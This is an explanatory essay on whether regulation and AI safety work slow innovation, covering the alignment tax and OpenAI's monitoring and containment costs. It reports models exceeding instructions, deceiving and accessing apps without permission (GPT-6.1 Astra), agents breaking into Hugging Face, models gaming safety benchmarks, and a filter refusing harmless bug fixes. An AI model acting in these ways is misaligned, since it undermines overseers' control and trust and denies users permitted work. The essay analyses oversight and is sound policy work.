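In the 1990s Michael Porter of Harvard Business School argued that strict environmental rules can benefit the firms that must obey them. A factory that must cut its waste may discover a cheaper way to work. The weak version of this Porter hypothesis is that rules prompt more innovation of some kind, and the strong version is that the savings exceed the cost of complying. *The Porter Hypothesis at 20* (2013), a research review by Stefan Ambec and colleagues, found fairly clear support for the weak version but mixed results for the strong one.

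Raphael Calel and Antoine Dechezleprêtre provided some of the best evidence for the weak version in 2016. They matched companies in the EU's carbon market, which have to pay for their emissions, with similar companies outside it. The carbon market increased patents for low-carbon technology by as much as 10% among the companies it covered, without reducing their other patents. The study's main weakness is that the largest polluters have few similar companies to be matched with. A law requiring AI developers to show that people can shut a model down might similarly lead to better shutdown methods, though this wouldn't prove that the law's benefits exceeded its costs.

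Regulators can also speed up innovation by saying clearly what they want. Ariel Dora Stern's *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017) compares the first company to seek approval for a new kind of high-risk medical device with the companies that followed. Pioneers waited 34% (about seven months) longer for approval. The novelty of the technology explained little of the delay, and approval became much faster once the FDA had published objective guidelines for a type of device. But the FDA may tend to publish guidelines when it already understands a device well, so the guidelines may not account for all of the improvement.

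The same agency can also work at very different speeds. In 2012 Congress let the FDA charge generic drug manufacturers a fee to pay for faster reviews, but Mulligan reports that the typical wait grew from 32 months to 42 by 2015. In 2017 a new commissioner made competition a priority, and Congress told the agency to review drugs with few competitors first. Monthly approvals rose from 54 to 73, then fell to 61 after he left. This is only a before-and-after comparison, but it suggests that how much an AI regulator slows innovation would depend partly on who runs it and what they are trying to achieve.

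The EU AI Act's regulatory sandboxes are meant to give developers some of this clarity. A developer can test a system under a regulator's supervision before selling it, and avoids fines if it follows the agreed plan. In *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025) expect sandboxes to help small firms comply faster. Britain has had a sandbox for financial technology since 2016. Giulio Cornelli and colleagues found that firms that entered it later raised about 15% more capital than firms that did not. But the regulator chose which firms to admit, and it may have chosen those that investors would have favored anyway.

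Eguiluz and colleagues also cite aviation. In 1959, a passenger in the United States or Canada had a 1 in 25,000 chance of a fatal accident on each departure. The chance in the United States and the EU is now about 1 in 29 million. They credit increasingly strict regulation, but no rich country left its airlines unregulated for comparison. Engines, radar and flight simulators also improved over the same period, and airlines had their own reasons to avoid crashes.

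Aviation shows that an industry can grow enormously under strict rules, but one of those rules blocked a whole line of innovation. In 1973 the United States banned civilian supersonic flight over land because of the noise, which left supersonic airliners with few profitable routes.

### What can be measured about AI rules

Laws written for AI are too new for comparisons like these, and sound causal estimates of their effect on innovation are lacking. The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so nobody can yet measure what happens when companies must obey them. A rule can deter companies before it takes effect, as GDPR may have done with apps, but the 2026 postponement makes it hard to tell what companies expected and when. The main duties in California's and New York's frontier AI laws fall on a handful of very large developers, which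 sell the same models in other states, so there is no good comparison group.

The closest thing to an experiment took place in Italy in spring 2023, when the country's privacy regulator stopped OpenAI from offering ChatGPT for about four weeks. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the work of Italian programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub with that of programmers elsewhere in Europe. Italian output fell by around 50% in the first two working days, then recovered. Meanwhile, many Italians turned to tools for getting around the block. The study shows that suddenly losing an AI tool is disruptive, but a two-day fall in output is very different from losing new products.

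Companies have also launched some AI products later in Europe. Google opened its chatbot Bard to EU users in July 2023, almost four months after the first American and British users got it. The Irish privacy regulator had raised questions about Bard before the EU launch. Europeans had to wait for Bard, but the rules did not stop Google from developing it.

### Whether rules protect large firms

The claim that rules protect large firms rests mainly on the fixed cost of complying, but an exemption for small firms changes the result. Suppose that complying with an AI law costs $1 million a year:

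| Annual revenue | Cost if every firm must comply | Cost if firms below $500 million are exempt |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 10% of revenue | Nothing |
| $499 million | 0.2% | Nothing |
| $500 million | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| $10 billion | 0.01% | 0.01% |

Without an exemption, the law costs the smallest firm a thousand times as large a share of its revenue as it costs the largest. An exemption like California's gives small firms a slight advantage, because only the larger firms pay.

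An exemption also creates a step like the one in France. For a company with revenue of $500 million and a profit margin of 10%, the $1 million is 2% of profits, close to the 2.6% that Aghion and colleagues estimate for the French laws. A few firms might stay just below the line to avoid this cost, though a start-up that expects to earn billions would not. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, calculate that small firms gain the most from the French threshold, while workers and, to a lesser extent, large firms lose. People who complain about regulatory capture expect the opposite, but a threshold that favors small firms still isn't good for the country if it keeps productive firms from growing.

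Political power might produce a different result. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) summarises the economist George Stigler's argument that capture is the predictable outcome of regulation, because a large firm has a lot at stake in a rule while each member of the public has very little. This is a good reason to expect large firms to try to write the rules. Whether they succeed depends on the rule, and the French threshold favours their smaller rivals.

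GDPR provides the best evidence that a law can help large firms. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg, in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, tracked the outside suppliers that more than 27,000 websites used for services such as advertising and measuring traffic. A week after the law took effect, websites were using 15% fewer suppliers for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to keep the biggest ones, especially those owned by Google and Facebook, so concentration among suppliers rose by 17%.

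Johnson and colleagues measured concentration by squaring each supplier's market share and adding the results. A market split 60% to 40% between two suppliers has a score of 0.36 + 0.16, or 0.52. If the split became 73% to 27%, the score would rise roughly 17%, to about 0.61.

The study's main weakness is that it mostly compared websites before and after the law, so it may have attributed the effects of other changes to the law. It also counted how many websites used a supplier, not how much the supplier earned. The overall effects had disappeared by the end of 2018, but they persisted among advertising suppliers, which regulators watched most closely. A law can therefore help large firms, but most of the measured effect here lasted only months.

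GDPR helped large suppliers partly because websites dropped small ones, and not only because compliance was expensive. Exemptions may therefore not fully protect small AI firms. A hospital buying an AI tool might prefer a famous company because it expects that company to satisfy the regulator, even if the law exempts the start-up. Stern also found that small firms were less likely to pioneer new kinds of medical device, where approval took longest. Clear public guidance would help with both problems, because it would let a start-up show customers and investors that it meets the standard.

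### What a count of products leaves out

Counts of new drugs, apps and investment deals don't measure how useful each one is. Peltzman's figures would have counted thalidomide as a new drug if the FDA had approved it. Many of the apps that Google removed may have been copies of popular apps with extra tracking software, according to the University of Oxford, but each counted as much as the original. An investment deal counts the same whether the start-up cures a disease or goes bankrupt.

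A few new products usually bring most of the benefit. Suppose 100 new apps bring their users 1,000 units of benefit, and one app accounts for 900 of those units. A rule that stops 50 apps at random has a 50% chance of stopping that app, so the expected loss is half the benefit. A rule that stops the 50 least beneficial apps blocks just as many but loses at most about 5% of the benefit.

Janßen and colleagues deal with this better than most, because they looked at how many people used the missing apps. But popularity reflects only what users gain, not the harm to other people, such as those whose phone numbers an app copied from a user's contacts. Their figures also exclude any value people get from privacy without noticing it. The omitted harm could be much larger with AI, since the people a model harms may never have used it.

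A count of innovations can also understate the harm a rule does, because it doesn't show whether one of the missing drugs, for example, would have been as important as penicillin. The French result is reassuring because radical patents did not fall. But Grabowski and colleagues report that most academic lists of important new drugs also showed a significant decline.

### How far AI resembles these industries

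The GDPR is a reasonable comparison for laws that affect thousands of companies, such as the EU AI Act's rules for anyone selling AI that screens job applicants, but a poor one for laws that cover a handful of frontier developers. Drug regulation is a closer comparison for laws that require approval before release, such as the proposed MONITOR Act.

A delay in approval would reduce the value of a frontier AI model more than that of a drug. The FDA took about seven months to approve a new drug in 1962 and about 27 months after 1967, according to Grabowski and colleagues. An extra 20 months matters little for a good drug, which may sell for decades, but a frontier model may be out of date within a year and so could be obsolete before its release.

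Some parts of testing would be faster for AI models than for drugs, because a laboratory can run thousands of tests on a model in a day, while a drug company has to wait for patients to recover or relapse. But a drug trial tests whether one unchanging substance treats one disease. A general-purpose model has too many uses for anyone to test them all, and it may behave differently when it detects a test. An AI regulator could therefore approve a model faster than the FDA approves a drug, but with less knowledge of what it was approving.

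Aviation became safer partly because investigators studied each crash and airlines changed their planes and procedures afterwards. Learning from accidents in this way would work for most AI accidents, including the attack on Hugging Face, which is a good argument for making developers report incidents. It would not work for an accident that killed most people. The studies of apps, drugs and French firms do not show how much innovation it is worth giving up to avoid such an accident.

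GDPR and the French laws discouraged small companies for which the cost of complying mattered, but training a frontier AI model costs hundreds of millions of dollars or more, so a fixed cost of $1 million would add less than 1% and is unlikely to stop anyone. The 1962 law roughly doubled the cost of a new drug. To do the same to a $500 million model, a regulator would have to require another $500 million of tests. It could have a similar effect by refusing half the models it reviewed, because companies would pay for two models, on average, to sell one.

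## Whether safety work slows AI development itself

When a laboratory tests and restrains its own models, even if no regulator requires it, the models may become safer but worse at their jobs, their release may be delayed, or the laboratory may have to spend more money, mostly on computing power and staff. Suppose a new coding model sometimes deletes files that it should leave alone. The laboratory could hold it back for a month and retrain it, pay for a second model to watch everything it does, or release it at once with a filter that blocks all deletions, including useful ones. Test scores alone would not show the month's delay or the expense of the second model.

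### How researchers measure the alignment tax

Researchers call whatever a developer gives up to make a model safer the alignment tax, or safety tax. They usually measure only the lost capability, by giving a model the same tests before and after safety training. *SAVeR²* (2026), a November paper on models that reason at length before they answer, uses scores on reasoning tests:

tax = score before safety training − score after it

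The tax is 4 points if a model's score falls from 80 to 76, and zero if the score rises or stays the same.

Under this definition, the whole fall counts as an effect of safety training. That may overstate the effect, because further training on almost anything can make a model worse at things it used to do well. A better experiment would also train a copy of the model on ordinary material for the same length of time. If the copy fell from 80 to 78, the safety examples would account for only 2 of the 4 points.

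The idea of a safety tax is older than chatbots. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) traces it to image-recognition systems that became less accurate on ordinary pictures after engineers trained them to resist doctored ones. The survey defines the tax as a loss that safety training "will inevitably" cause. This is a bad definition because it assumes the loss is inevitable, which the experiments are supposed to test.

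### Results from 2022

OpenAI and Anthropic both measured the tax in 2022 on models they had trained from human feedback. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes OpenAI's method. People wrote good answers to sample requests and ranked several of the model's own answers, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to produce the kind of answer they ranked highly. The resulting model, InstructGPT, did worse than GPT-3 on some tests of reading comprehension and translation, but OpenAI recovered much of the loss by mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into the new training.

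People still preferred InstructGPT by a wide margin. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, to the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The extra training for the largest InstructGPT took less than 2% of the computing power OpenAI used to train GPT-3.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant*, Bai and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic found that small models did worse on many tests after training from human feedback. Larger models, with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters, did better than before when the prompt contained no examples, and about as well when it contained some.

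Training from human feedback made models more useful, so companies would have paid for it even with no interest in safety. Because this training was both safety work and product development, it is hard to isolate the resources that went to safety.

### Safety scores that rise with capability

Progress on safety can also be confused with progress in general capability. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared dozens of models and found that scores on many safety benchmarks correlate highly with the models' general capability and with the computing power used to train them. A company could therefore present an ordinary capability improvement as progress on safety, which is what the title refers to.

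Suppose a company's old model scores 70 on a safety test and its new one scores 80. If other companies' models of the same general ability also score about 80, the company's safety team may have added nothing. The alignment tax would also appear to be zero, since the new model is better at everything. Testing one model before and after safety training avoids this mistake, because the model's size stays the same.

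Safety benchmarks that correlate with capability can still be useful. If a more capable model really gives fewer false answers, its users benefit whatever the cause. But a test that mostly tracks capability can't show whether safety work is keeping up with capability.

### Reasoning models since 2025

Newer measurements show larger losses than the 2022 results might suggest. In *Safety Tax* (2025), training models to reason made them better at hard problems but more likely to answer harmful requests, and safety training then reversed both changes. Training on blunt refusals made the models safer than training on safety examples with worked reasoning, but it also reduced their accuracy more, possibly because a model trained on short refusals learns to reason less on every task.

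*Safety Tax* describes the trade-off as apparently unavoidable, but only tested developers who teach reasoning first and safety second. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) shows how much the tax can vary even between two models of similar size. Its researchers added a small trainable layer that steers a model towards answers people approve of, and could adjust how strongly it steered. These are the scores with the strength at zero and at 2:

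| Test | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | Qwen 2.5, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 59.8 → 60.0 | 71.4 → 69.3 |
| General knowledge in Chinese | 47.6 → 48.0 | 81.8 → 80.5 |
| School mathematics | 57.0 → 54.7 | 82.2 → 65.5 |
| Truthfulness | 54.3 → 61.1 | 56.4 → 61.1 |

The paper describes the loss of reasoning ability as slight, which is fair for Llama but not for Qwen. Llama's mathematics score fell by about 2 points, which could easily be chance on a test of some 1,300 questions. Qwen's fell by nearly 17 points, a fifth of its score. Both models became more truthful while their mathematics got worse, so greater general ability can't explain the gain in truthfulness.

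Other researchers have looked for ways to avoid the tax. *Alignment Pretraining*, from January 2026, tested whether a model behaves better if its first stage of training includes invented documents in which AI systems behave well. On a set of tests for misaligned behaviour, the share of bad answers fell from 45% to 9%, and the paper reports only a marginal effect on general capability. It also counts a method's complexity as part of the tax, since developers are less likely to use a method that disrupts their normal work. Its own method needs no new algorithm. *SAVeR²* keeps safety training later in the process but tries to protect reasoning by using moderately difficult examples and rewards that a program can check.

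*EvalSafetyGap*, a June 2026 survey, concludes that researchers should measure safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that one must reduce the other. That seems right, since safety work does make some models less useful, but the size of the loss depends on the method, the model and the test. Nearly all the public measurements also come from models far smaller than frontier models, and Bai's results are a reason to doubt that the figures apply to larger ones.

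A low tax can be a bad sign. *EvalSafetyGap* discusses a hypothesis that some safety training changes whether a model refuses a request much more than it changes what the model knows or how it reasons. That would explain why such training takes little away from the model's capabilities, but it would also mean that anyone who gets past the refusal can still reach the dangerous knowledge. The survey warns that the evidence comes from selected models and doesn't show that safety in general is only a filter added at the end.

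Models may also learn to pass the tests without becoming safer. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that it is hard to tell whether a company's training has taught its models to game the alignment benchmarks. If it has, a before-and-after comparison would measure what is lost by making models look safe.

### What monitoring and containment cost OpenAI

The best public figures on safety work other than training come from OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, a few weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning, one kind of training, for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Many other experiments were waiting for more secure computers, and OpenAI wrote that meeting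 the new standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

OpenAI also began monitoring many more of its training runs. Simple detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert staff, who must pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. Checking in stages saves computing power. For example, if detectors use 5% as much computing power as the model, and a full investigation uses as much as the activity it examines, then investigating 15% of the activity brings the total to 20%, while investigating all of it would bring the total to 105%. OpenAI estimates that its own monitoring also uses roughly 20% of the computing power that the monitored models use.

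Monitoring AI systems can take a lot of computing power, but it needn't make a laboratory fall further behind every year. Suppose a laboratory's computing power doubles annually, and monitoring everything means it needs 20% more to do the same work. It will have that much about three months later. If the overhead stays at 20%, the lag stays at about three months. A laboratory that monitors only its riskiest work would have a shorter lag.

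It is debatable how much of this delay was due to oversight. OpenAI acknowledged that its earlier monitoring had not covered every run in which models used tools. Some of the delay therefore came from adding safeguards in a hurry after an accident, and building them earlier might have caused less delay. The stricter rules also held up safety research, which needs the same computers, although OpenAI moved that research to secure computers first.

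On 7 August OpenAI gave a second reason for caution, saying that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in its next model, Astra, and would slow the model's development until it had the right safeguards. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), this might be the first time a frontier laboratory had committed to slowing one of its own models because of such abilities. Anthropic had once promised to pause training if a model's abilities exceeded the company's ability to control them, but it withdrew the promise in February 2026, arguing that a pause by one developer could leave the world less safe if others carried on. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, described OpenAI's August measures as a pause in frontier training and a shift of resources towards safety. By late September, according to Cotra, OpenAI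 and Anthropic had both reported slowing reinforcement learning to improve safety.

### The model that OpenAI shelved

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September and planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra for ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). It cancelled the October release on 28 September. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model had shown what the company considered high levels of deception, and that it went beyond what people had asked it to do without checking with them.

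The new model's fault was closely connected to its improvement. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that people expected the model to be much better at working without help. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that it had become more persistent, and that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. Training for persistence can encourage an agent to keep trying when a website fails to load, which is useful, but also when it lacks permission to open a file, which is dangerous.

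The decision was also convenient for OpenAI, because AI executives were due to meet President Trump in Washington the next day to discuss safety. But making a good impression would hardly justify giving up a major product, so the test results were probably a large part of the reason.

GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, as Mowshowitz recorded in *AI #195*, so users went without an improved Astra for between a few days and two months. This measures the delay only roughly, because GPT-6.2 is a different version. OpenAI might have released it in November anyway, or might have finished it sooner if its researchers had not spent time on GPT-6.1's problems. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, said that the company's stricter requirements were slowing releases. That is good evidence that there was some delay, but it doesn't show how long it was.

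The loss to OpenAI was probably larger than the loss to the public. A programmer who wanted a better coding agent in October could use one from Anthropic or Google, and OpenAI would lose the sale. This helps explain why laboratories that hold back want their rivals to hold back too. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared safety standards for all laboratories in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from 30 November. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before they passed each agreed level of capability. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI said its own pauses had hurt it competitively.

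### Fast progress does not make oversight free

AI companies released new models in quick succession during this period of caution. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna in September alone. Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, its fourth model in seven weeks according to *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) by Artificial Analysis, an independent tester. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, also in November.

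Whether safety work slows AI development depends on how fast the laboratories would have moved without it. Suppose AI tools make research 50% faster than it was a year ago, and safety work reduces that new speed by a tenth. Research is still 35% faster than last year, and outside observers can't see the reduction. A supporter of oversight would be wrong to infer from the 35% increase that safety work causes no slowdown worth worrying about. An opponent would make the same mistake by blaming safety work for a slow year in which chips were scarce.

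Counting releases is also a poor way to measure progress. Some new models extend what AI can do, while others mainly do the same things more cheaply. Artificial Analysis found that Neon performed about as well as Fable 5.2 as a coding agent, at roughly half the cost per task. Release dates also reflect factors unrelated to a laboratory's own safety work, such as the US government's request that OpenAI stagger the release of GPT-5.6, described in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* (Stan, 2026).

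Laboratories released many capable models in autumn 2026, so the safety work they were doing at the time was not enough to stop development. Their pace is much weaker evidence about the effect of stricter oversight, such as a compulsory wait between models, because they had not yet tried most such measures.

### What safety work has achieved

The effort that safety work takes matters less if the work succeeds, and AI has begun to reduce that effort for some tasks. In August 2026 Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported, in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, that AI agents working as alignment researchers at Anthropic reduced ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods did better than ideas from 28 experienced human researchers.

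An AI agent can try hundreds of ideas overnight if a score tells it which ones worked, but nobody knows how to score the failures that worry people most. Somebody also has to judge which research is worth doing, and models are bad at that. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose the better of two safety proposals in 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Random guessing would do at least that well about one time in 25, and a lucky score is more likely when several models are tested. When Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models in November, two scored near chance and one below it.

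AI has also reduced the work needed to secure software. In October, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written computer-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Anthropic's account of the project, notes that similar work on a single operating-system kernel, seL4, had taken experts 20 person-years. In some cases Claude first had to fix bugs in the code. One proof shows that certain test programs for a chip library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

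Agents that escape from a sandbox usually need a software flaw, so proofs like these could make containment stronger and cheaper. But a proof covers only the property someone specified, so a program proven free of memory errors will still run commands from an agent that has stolen a password. The project also supports the accelerationist argument that delaying AI can delay this kind of protection, since a less capable model could not have written the proofs.

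None of this shows that safety work has kept frontier models safe so far. In October, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. The models' safety record while they lack that capability shouldn't be taken as evidence of how well the safeguards or training work.

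The reviewers called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was short and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing. A reviewer with more access might have found stronger safeguards or more problems.

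The protection that comes from models' limited capability may not last. METR had much more access to Anthropic's private data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026). It again found that the July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated AI research. Meanwhile, visible reasoning, which a model writes out before it answers, is becoming a less reliable aid to oversight.

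### Which kinds of oversight are cheap

Disclosure and outside review of documents seem to slow development only slightly. A laboratory that has already tested a model needs little extra time to publish the results, and METR's October review didn't require Anthropic to stop any training. Some alignment training also seems to cause little delay, particularly when developers include it from the start, though the evidence for that comes from small models.

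OpenAI's experience suggests that containment, constant monitoring and holding back finished models can take a fifth of the computing power they cover and delay research by weeks. These measures also deal most directly with agents that escape or exceed their instructions, so a laboratory can't replace them with less demanding safety work, such as publishing a report about a weak sandbox without fixing it.

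Nobody has yet measured how much several other proposals would slow AI development. Anthropic didn't promise to admit embedded evaluators until September 2026, and the 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei proposes hasn't been tried. Economists' studies of other industries can't provide the missing measurements. It is also largely unknown how much excessive caution harms users. When a filter stops a programmer from fixing a harmless bug, as Anthropic's filter on Fable 5 sometimes does, the lost work doesn't appear in a benchmark score or a release date.
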